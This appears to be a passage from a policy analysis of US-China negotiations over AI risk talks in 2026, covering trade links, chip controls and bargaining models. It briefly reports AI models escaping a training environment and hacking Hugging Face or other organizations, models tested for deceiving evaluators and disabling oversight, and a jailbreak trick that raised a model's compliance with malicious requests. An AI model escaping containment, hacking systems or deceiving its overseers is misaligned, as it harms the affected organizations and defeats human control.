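Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is the main evidence that the presidents agreed on anything about military AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. The only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

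Xi's words are consistent with what Bessent described but do not confirm it, because Xi had said much the same about human control in Shanghai in July, when he was not addressing Washington. The Chinese account's omission of what Bessent described is not a denial, since the account appeared the day before his interview.

On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 Lima statement had a firmer basis, since Sullivan describes it as a joint statement by the two presidents. In Shenzhen, the presidents may have agreed in conversation without settling any wording. Chinese officials may also have been unwilling to publicly commit their armed forces to a rule whose scope even Bessent described in two different ways.

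Whatever the reason, the silence could be useful to Beijing. Bessent had called the understanding one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, so Washington would be embarrassed if China denied it and pleased if China put it in writing. Beijing could ask for something in return for a written version in Miami, though it would have more success if it had not already said publicly, in Shanghai and Shenzhen, that it favours human control.

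Bessent tried, at least in words, to keep the understanding separate from the chip dispute. He said that competition had "nothing to do" with a rule against launching major military operations without human involvement, and in the same interview he defended the new limits on remote access. No Chinese official seems to have contradicted him.

### Why the Treasury's role matters

American and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September with trade, AI and critical minerals on the agenda. The most urgent item was the trade truce, then due to expire on 10 November, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Washington was also pressing for more rare-earth magnets.

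The Americans at Geneva in 2024 came from the National Security Council and the State Department. If their Chinese counterparts had offered a better discussion of AI risks in return for lower tariffs, the Americans would have had to take the idea to other departments, any of which could have objected. Bessent and He Lifeng could discuss such an exchange directly and take it to their presidents four days later. They could also do so privately, without putting a demand in writing that critics might find.

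By the end of that week the two governments had extended the truce to 10 January and agreed on the incident channel. Xi praised a new trade arrangement as good news for both countries, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). Beijing might have accepted the American proposal on AI to help secure the longer truce, or Washington might have agreed to the extension partly to get the channel. But both sides had their own reasons to avoid another tariff war, so each may have been willing to extend the truce without a concession in return.

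Sharing negotiators also exposes the AI talks to problems unrelated to AI, even if neither side uses the talks as leverage. Suppose that in a given year the AI talks have a 5% chance of breaking down on their own, and the trade talks have a 20% chance. If the two risks are independent and a breakdown in the trade talks also stops the AI talks, the chance that the AI talks stop rises from 5% to 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.8).

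But the arrangement also raises the monthly loss to a side that deliberately suspends the talks, which is c in the earlier condition for a profitable suspension. In 2024 Beijing could cancel a separate nuclear dialogue without disturbing anything else. If it refused to discuss AI with Bessent in 2026, it would insult the man with whom it was negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of Chinese goods.

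Chips fit this channel less well than tariffs do. Greer had said the September talks excluded chip controls, and the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, writes most of those rules. Trump's administration was divided over how far to restrict China's access to technology when he went to Shenzhen, as IANS reported in *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026). Bessent had voiced disagreements with Lutnick over AI chips, though he played them down after the summit.

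Yet the Treasury and the State Department had helped draft the latest chip curbs, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Bessent, the American most publicly committed to the AI dialogue, therefore ran a department that had worked on the rule most likely to endanger it. Either he did not expect Beijing to suspend the talks, or he was prepared to take that risk.

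### Who looked eager?

Bessent was open about his interest. On 10 November he featured the dialogue prominently in a speech that also covered tariff cuts, farm purchases and a new investment board, and ten days later he was promoting the military understanding on television. In the earlier bargaining example, one enthusiastic speech led the other side to raise its demand. Beijing had heard several such speeches by then, but it made no public demand on chips in return for the talks.

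Beijing may have discounted Bessent's enthusiasm because he was also speaking to American voters and banks. Trump, by contrast, said he was reluctant to add guardrails, even at the September summit where he agreed to the channel. His reluctance seems to have been sincere, since he had said similar things for months, but it was also useful because it gave Beijing reason to doubt that he would offer much for a safety agreement. The November rule was stronger evidence, because a government desperate to protect a dialogue would probably not have issued the rule three days before a summit.

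In Shenzhen, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" after mentioning agricultural products and energy, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. He apparently treated it as one more item of business.

Beijing expressed general willingness to cooperate but avoided commitments. In July, according to Xinhua, the foreign ministry's Lin Jian said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the presidents had agreed on AI. Wang Yi and the commerce ministry made similar statements in the autumn. Beijing may have left the date of the November round open to look less keen, but Washington did not announce a date either.

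Beijing did give way on a small matter, Washington's use of the term "super intelligence". Asked about the term on 26 September, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, Xinhua reported, but the ministry itself kept saying "artificial intelligence". In Wagner's terms, this was a concession within the talks, and Beijing gave up almost nothing by making it.

Xi was much less reserved toward Trump personally. He met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, and the two men hugged beside the plane. Xi had not met any other foreign leader at the airport since taking power in 2012, Ng reported. Trump had met Xi at the airport in September, so Xi was partly returning a courtesy. But the welcome came a day after Xi's government had accused Trump's of economic coercion.

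That week, Beijing may have been the more eager side. As host of the regional summit, it wanted a smooth visit, and Washington could tighten the chip rules at little risk because Xi was unlikely to turn his guest away. This would fit the principle of least interest, with Washington as the side that cared less. But Beijing's aim was a good relationship with Trump, and there is little sign that AI risk talks were a large part of that.

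### Why did Beijing not walk out?

The trade truce is the most obvious explanation for China's restraint, because retaliating in November could have endangered the tariff cuts and the truce. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) noted that the new mineral deadline roughly matched the end of the truce. The deadline falls 17 days after the truce ends.

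But the truce was also in force in August, when Beijing did retaliate. It explains Beijing's restraint over minerals and tariffs better than its restraint over the AI talks. Suspending a dialogue was a natural way to protest without harming trade, much as it had been in 2022 and 2024. The truce protects the AI talks only if Beijing believed that suspending them would endanger the truce, which is plausible when Bessent and He handle both.

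Low demand for the H200 is a less complete explanation. If Chinese companies placed few orders, as Bessent said, Beijing had little reason to bargain for more licences, which fits the lack of any public request for them. But the November rule affected rented access to better chips, which Moonshot's reported fears suggest Chinese developers wanted very much, so Beijing could have been angry about the rule even if it was indifferent to the H200.

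Beijing's own interest in the talks is harder to judge. Such interest would explain why the commerce ministry urged Washington to use the dialogue while protesting at the October curbs, and why Xi raised AI safety in Shenzhen three days after the new rule. But these were only statements, and Beijing has not shown that it would give up anything valuable to keep the talks going. In 2026 it never had to choose between the AI talks and a serious response to chip controls, because it held back on both.

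Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thought Trump mattered most, and called him "Xi's best option". She told China Money Network that Chinese officials blamed the new curbs partly on divisions inside the administration. They wanted to stay close to the president and "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of his team before the Miami summit. The AI talks were Bessent's project, so on this view suspending them would have hurt an official Beijing needed against those who wanted tougher controls.

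Beijing also had reason to expect stricter chip controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said that Democrats were preparing to press for them once the new Congress met in January. Expecting this, Chinese officials might save countermeasures for the next round or try to settle as much as possible with Trump first. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should manage the disagreements they could not resolve immediately and keep them from escalating.

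The truce and the Miami summit explain the timing best, because they gave Beijing reasons to hold back all its threats for a few weeks. Its interest in AI safety may have helped, but the events of November can be explained without it. When any countermeasures come should help to separate these explanations. If they follow soon after the Miami summit, while the truce is still in force, Beijing was probably waiting for the summit. If they come only after the truce ends on 10 January, the tariffs mattered more. If Beijing then retaliates over chips but keeps sending officials to discuss AI accidents, that will be the first strong evidence that it wants the talks for their own sake.

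## How can the more eager side avoid paying for the talks?

In the earlier bargaining example, government A's concession for AI risk talks is half the gap between the most it would give up (V_A/k) and what B gains from talking (V_B). A can narrow the gap by making B want the talks more or by needing them less itself. It can also make suspending the talks less rewarding for B. Most published proposals come from Americans who assume that Washington is the more eager side, but Beijing could use many of them if the roles were reversed.

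### Maximum pressure

McGuire wants Washington to hold a narrow dialogue on safety while closing every gap in its chip controls, a policy he calls "maximum pressure". He thinks Beijing will refuse real limits on its AI as long as it expects to catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He estimates that tighter controls could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, so that Beijing would gain from talks that put even modest limits on American models. He prefers this to loosening the controls and hoping for the best, or waiting for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened American and Soviet ones.

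In the model, this raises V_B by making B worse off without talks. With k at 1, raising V_B from 4 to 8 cuts A's concession from 3 to 1, and raising it to 10 removes the concession. But if reduced chip sales and Chinese retaliation leave A worse off by more than 2, the pressure is not worth applying for the talks alone. McGuire would still have a reason to apply it, because he wants a long lead anyway.

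The evidence on chips supports his forecast better than the evidence on models does. In a spring 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire told host Sebastian Mallaby that Huawei would probably produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. He expected Nvidia's best chip, then about five times better than Huawei's, to be seventeen times better within two years. Yet Mallaby said Chinese developers were only three to six months behind after more than three years of controls. McGuire acknowledged large loopholes, including that Chinese companies could rent American computing power, which the November 2026 rule has since restricted. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that export controls cannot stop the most advanced AI from spreading. If that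 is right, even strict enforcement may not produce the lead McGuire wants.

A longer lead might also make Beijing less willing to accept limits, if Chinese strategists are as reluctant to negotiate from behind as several American observers report. The best testimony for McGuire's view comes from Mark Beall's column in Townhall. Every Chinese counterpart Beall met in China brought up American policies. They complained about export controls and restrictions on remote computing, then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managed risk. Beall concluded that the pressure was working, but his counterparts may simply have wanted the controls lifted. Beall also blames the failure of the Geneva talks on a lack of American leverage, although Washington had been restricting advanced chips since October 2022.

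Washington may never fully try McGuire's strategy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares bargaining over the controls with enforcing them robustly, and treats a middle path as more likely than either. The middle path could be the worst result for McGuire if the controls were tight enough to anger Beijing but too loose to extend the lead.

### Does a lead make talks easier?

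Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo released on the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, recommends much the same controls. The company supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts and argues that such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, ideally 12 to 24 months. In the memo's better scenario, American companies release models in 2028 that are as big an advance as Mythos was, and China has no comparable models until 2029 or 2030.

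Such a delay would give Americans time to fix their software before Chinese models could help attackers find the flaws. With access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In the model, the delay leaves A better off if no talks happen, so A concedes less even if B's interest in talks doesn't increase.

Anthropic fears that a close race would lead to rushed testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers were less careful, but not that falling further behind would make them more careful. They might cut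 more corners to catch up.

American companies already had a lead in the summer of 2026, but it did not prevent serious accidents. In July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three organizations that month. Anthropic could reply that the lead was too short to let anyone slow down.

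Triolo objects to the way Anthropic would build the lead. In a passage quoted by Domino Theory, he wrote that a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and theft "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier." In the model, this means the pressure lowers V_B, which raises A's concession.

There is some evidence of the resentment Triolo predicted. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the memo "inexplicably ill-timed" because it advised tougher measures when it could have encouraged dialogue. Still, Chinese officials came to New York to discuss AI three months after the article appeared. But Triolo's warning was about technical discussions, and a government can send officials to a meeting while telling its experts to reveal nothing. Both he and Anthropic could be right if pressure makes Beijing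 more willing to attend talks but less willing to be open in them.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, raises another drawback in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. A future agreement might rely on hardware inside chips to check how developers use them. Tighter controls would undermine such cooperation, and China would have less reason to accept American monitoring if it built its own chips. Ding also doubts that a large lead is necessarily safer, citing theoretical work in which extra competitors make a race more dangerous under some conditions and less dangerous under others. He accepts that the controls may still be worthwhile, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge their drawbacks.

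### Chips for safety

Mallaby would consider loosening controls in exchange for talks. He wants an agreement on AI safety like those Washington and Moscow reached on nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China.

In the podcast, he says he thinks Washington had to choose in 2022 between trying to keep AI from China and working with China to keep it from terrorists and rogue states. By choosing the first, he argues, it lost the partner it needed for the second. Open models worry him most, because nobody can switch off a copy that an attacker has downloaded. If Washington banned them and Beijing did not, the rest of the world would use Chinese ones. He suggests a bargain like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets countries have civilian nuclear power if they do not build weapons. The United States and China would supply AI to other countries on condition that nobody released dangerous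 open models.

In the model's terms, Mallaby thinks k is low, because Washington loses little by giving up controls that do not hold China back. He also wants a result much more valuable than a meeting. If a pact that kept dangerous models from terrorists were worth 30 to Washington, it would be reasonable to concede chips at a loss of 12 to get it, but not to get talks worth 10.

McGuire answered that competition did not rule out such a deal, and that Washington need not supply advanced technology to get it, because the deal would also be in China's interest. He noted that China did not join the non-proliferation treaty until 1992, more than two decades after other countries signed it. That delay partly supports Mallaby, because it shows how long Beijing can stay out of an arrangement that others think would benefit it. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chinese companies also use open models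 to spread their technology at home and abroad. Beijing might therefore want compensation for restricting them, even if it fears terrorists as much as Washington does.

It is unclear how much Washington could gain in the talks by offering chips. According to MacCarthy, Chinese authorities do not want to depend on American chips that Washington could cut off at any time, and would rather accept weaker domestic ones for a while. But Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese companies may want chips that their government would prefer them not to buy. If so, a concession that mainly pleased the companies would get Washington little from Beijing.

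The exchange would also be hard to reverse, because China would keep the chips if it later abandoned its safety promises. Rented computing power would suit Mallaby's bargain better, because American providers could in principle cut it off. McGuire mentioned this as an argument for letting Chinese companies use American data centres, but Mallaby doubted that providers could always tell which customers were Chinese.

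Singer rejects both any "chips for safety" deal and a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition. He thinks narrow talks no longer need such a concession, because Chinese researchers have begun testing for extreme risks themselves. The two governments could start by comparing how to organize red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. This is a reasonable approach to talks about testing, which both sides can find useful, but it does less to answer Mallaby, who wants Beijing to restrict something it values.

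### Talks that are hard to hold hostage

MacCarthy and Schonander propose avoiding concessions by holding regular technical meetings instead of negotiations. Experts from both governments would share research, tests and safeguards for a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each government would adopt safeguards without requiring the other to do the same, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any American attempt to make China give up open models.

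There is a Cold War precedent in permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon. McGuire said the United States quietly cooperated with the Soviet Union on them because neither government wanted a thief or a rogue officer to use its weapons. Each had its own reason to install the locks, whatever happened in the rest of their rivalry.

If B walks out of talks like these, A keeps the safeguards it has already adopted, so it loses less and is less likely to make a concession to bring B back. But B also loses less by leaving. In the earlier example, B had a 0.3 chance of winning a concession worth 6 and lost 0.2 a month during a year's suspension, so its expected loss from walking out was greater than its expected gain. If more modest talks reduce that loss to 0.1 a month, B can expect to gain by walking out as long as its chance of winning the concession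 is above 0.2. More modest talks are therefore safer only if A becomes much more willing to do without them.

A government that wants to show anger may also suspend the talks, because it loses so little by doing so. If B does this, A should treat the suspension as a protest and wait, because a concession would teach B that suspending talks wins concessions.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on existing dialogues to design a more durable one. They find that the US and China can keep talking about shared risks when the meetings are regular and narrow and both sides see some value in them. In the standing dialogue they propose, the two sides would agree on definitions, routinely exchange information, set procedures for warnings and review incidents. They base it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces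 discuss safety at sea.

Yet the meetings under that agreement were among those Beijing cancelled after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. They resumed in April 2024. This suggests that a routine dialogue can still be suspended, though it can recover.

A channel can also fail without anyone suspending it. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that during the balloon incident of 2023 the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a dedicated AI line because existing ones have gaps in speed, expertise, procedures and resilience, but even a well-designed line needs someone with permission to answer it.

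Kimmel would begin with information that can be shared without giving up much, and leave export controls to the economic talks. He asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The survey is tiny and Kimmel found most of the participants through his own contacts, but the people who had negotiated with China expected even a narrow agenda to be difficult.

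If the AI talks were completely separate from the trade talks and run by their own teams of experts, a trade dispute would be less likely to disrupt them. But Beijing could also suspend them more easily, because doing so would not insult Bessent.

### Why one side cannot do it alone

Compartmentalization requires both governments to refrain from linking issues, and either can start linking them again whenever it sees an advantage. In the same way, Ruth can tell Omar that his van has nothing to do with the wall, but he still decides whether to come on Saturday.

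In September 2021 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. Washington wanted to keep climate separate from other disputes, but eleven months later Beijing suspended the climate talks over Taiwan.

Asking to keep the talks separate from other disputes can itself reveal eagerness, since the side that wants the talks more has more to lose if they are linked. The other side may want something in return for agreeing. Beall, for example, wants a "competition floor" above which Washington would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls. Below it, the two countries would coordinate on dangers such as runaway AI, whatever happened in the rest of the relationship. A Chinese official could object that this would leave Washington free to apply pressure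 while protecting the talks it wanted. Qin Gang made much the same complaint about guardrails in 2023.

Washington, too, would have to keep safety talks separate from the export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the talks to pursue the controls' aim of limiting what Chinese models can do. If American officials pressed China to stop releasing open models, Beijing would have reason to doubt that Washington was keeping the two apart.

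A government can act alone to make itself unable to offer a particular concession, as Schelling's bargainers did. If Congress wrote the chip controls into law, Bessent could not trade them for a meeting, and Beijing would gain little by asking. But Washington would also lose the chance to make a good trade later, including Mallaby's. Beijing could still ask for tariff cuts, or stay away if it saw little use in the talks.

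### Managing without the official channel

A government that can protect itself without the talks has less reason to make concessions for them. Domestic safety rules are the most direct protection, because a government can make laboratories test and contain their models without its rival's agreement. The Trump administration has a process for reviewing models before release, which the German Marshall Fund describes as only nominally voluntary.

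American policy has not been steady enough to rely on. On 12 June 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to two new Anthropic models, then lifted the directive less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls this approach volatile and argues that it undercuts safety worldwide. Stable rules would burden American companies somewhat and reduce accidents in their laboratories, but would not prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory or the release of a dangerous Chinese model.

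Allies can help limit the damage. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving selected organizations access to Mythos, has grown to 150 members in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The G7 group of rich democracies has also discussed an American-led coalition on AI rules. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the American government's approach to AI as voluntary and focused on adoption, and notes that the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Governments that hesitate to regulate at home will struggle to agree on strict international rules. Allies also can't tell Washington what has gone wrong inside a Chinese laboratory.

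Scientists and companies can exchange some of what officials would exchange in talks. Geopolitechs reports that they did so while the official dialogue stalled. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents and finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. It also describes a statement scientists from both countries agreed on in Beijing, which set "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. Companies sometimes go further than their governments. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI accepted safety pledges for companies, although China did not join the governments' statement.

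These exchanges require few concessions, but a scientist cannot promise that an army will respect a red line, and in a crisis only a government can credibly deny ordering an attack.

Either side can disclose what it knows about AI risk without the other's agreement, but doing so doesn't oblige the other to reveal anything. American companies already publish tests in which their models try to deceive evaluators or disable oversight. These results can raise V_B by convincing Beijing that the danger is real. Publishing the safeguards as well may lower V_B, because Beijing no longer has to attend talks to learn about them. Washington could hold back the safeguards to make the talks more attractive, but Chinese developers would then be less able to prevent accidents that might harm Americans.

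The rival can develop outside options too. Suppose better defences give each government 2 without talks. If k is 1, the two improvements cancel out and A's concession stays at 3. If k is 2, the concession rises from 0.5 to 1, because A's improvement counts for only half as much as B's. A's concession falls only if A improves its own position by more than k times as much as B does.

### The cost of feigned indifference

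A government that wants talks can hide its interest and wait for the other to ask, which seems to require the fewest concessions. But if both governments do this, talks that both want may never start.

Suppose talks are worth V to each government, and a government that asks alone has to make a concession that costs it s and is worth s to the other. If both ask, neither concedes. If neither asks, there are no talks and both get nothing. Let q be the chance that the other government asks. Asking and waiting are equally attractive when

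qV + (1 − q)(V − s) = q(V + s),

which gives q = 1 − s/V. If both governments behave this way, each waits with probability s/V, and the chance that neither asks is (s/V)². The table shows the results when the talks are worth 10 to each.

| Concession for asking alone (s) | Chance that each government waits | Chance of no talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 40% | 16% |
| 6 | 60% | 36% |
| 8 | 80% | 64% |

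Failures rise quickly as the burden of asking grows, even though the talks are equally valuable in every row. If both governments expected the same one to ask every time, the talks would always happen, but that government would always bear the burden. A fairer solution is to set the next meeting's date before the current one ends and take turns hosting, so that neither has to ask. The September 2026 agreement promised another round by November but left the exact date open.

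Feigned indifference also misleads people at home. Kimmel argues that signals from leaders give officials the political cover they need for practical work. Without that cover, a ministry may not recruit experts or prepare an agenda. Companies may hold back as well. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all favoured slowing the development of the most powerful models, but the Center for American Progress warned that key groups might not take up the idea until the American or Chinese government treated it as at least possible. A government that hid its interest to get better terms could enter the talks with nobody prepared for them.

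A keen government can instead say openly that it wants the talks while holding firm on what it will not give up. Under Nash's rule, A can admit that the talks are worth 10 to it and still concede nothing to a B that values them at 4, if every available concession would hurt A at least 2.5 times as much as it helped B. Washington came close to this in November 2026, when Bessent promoted the dialogue while his government tightened the chip rules. This approach works only if the other government sees some value in attending.
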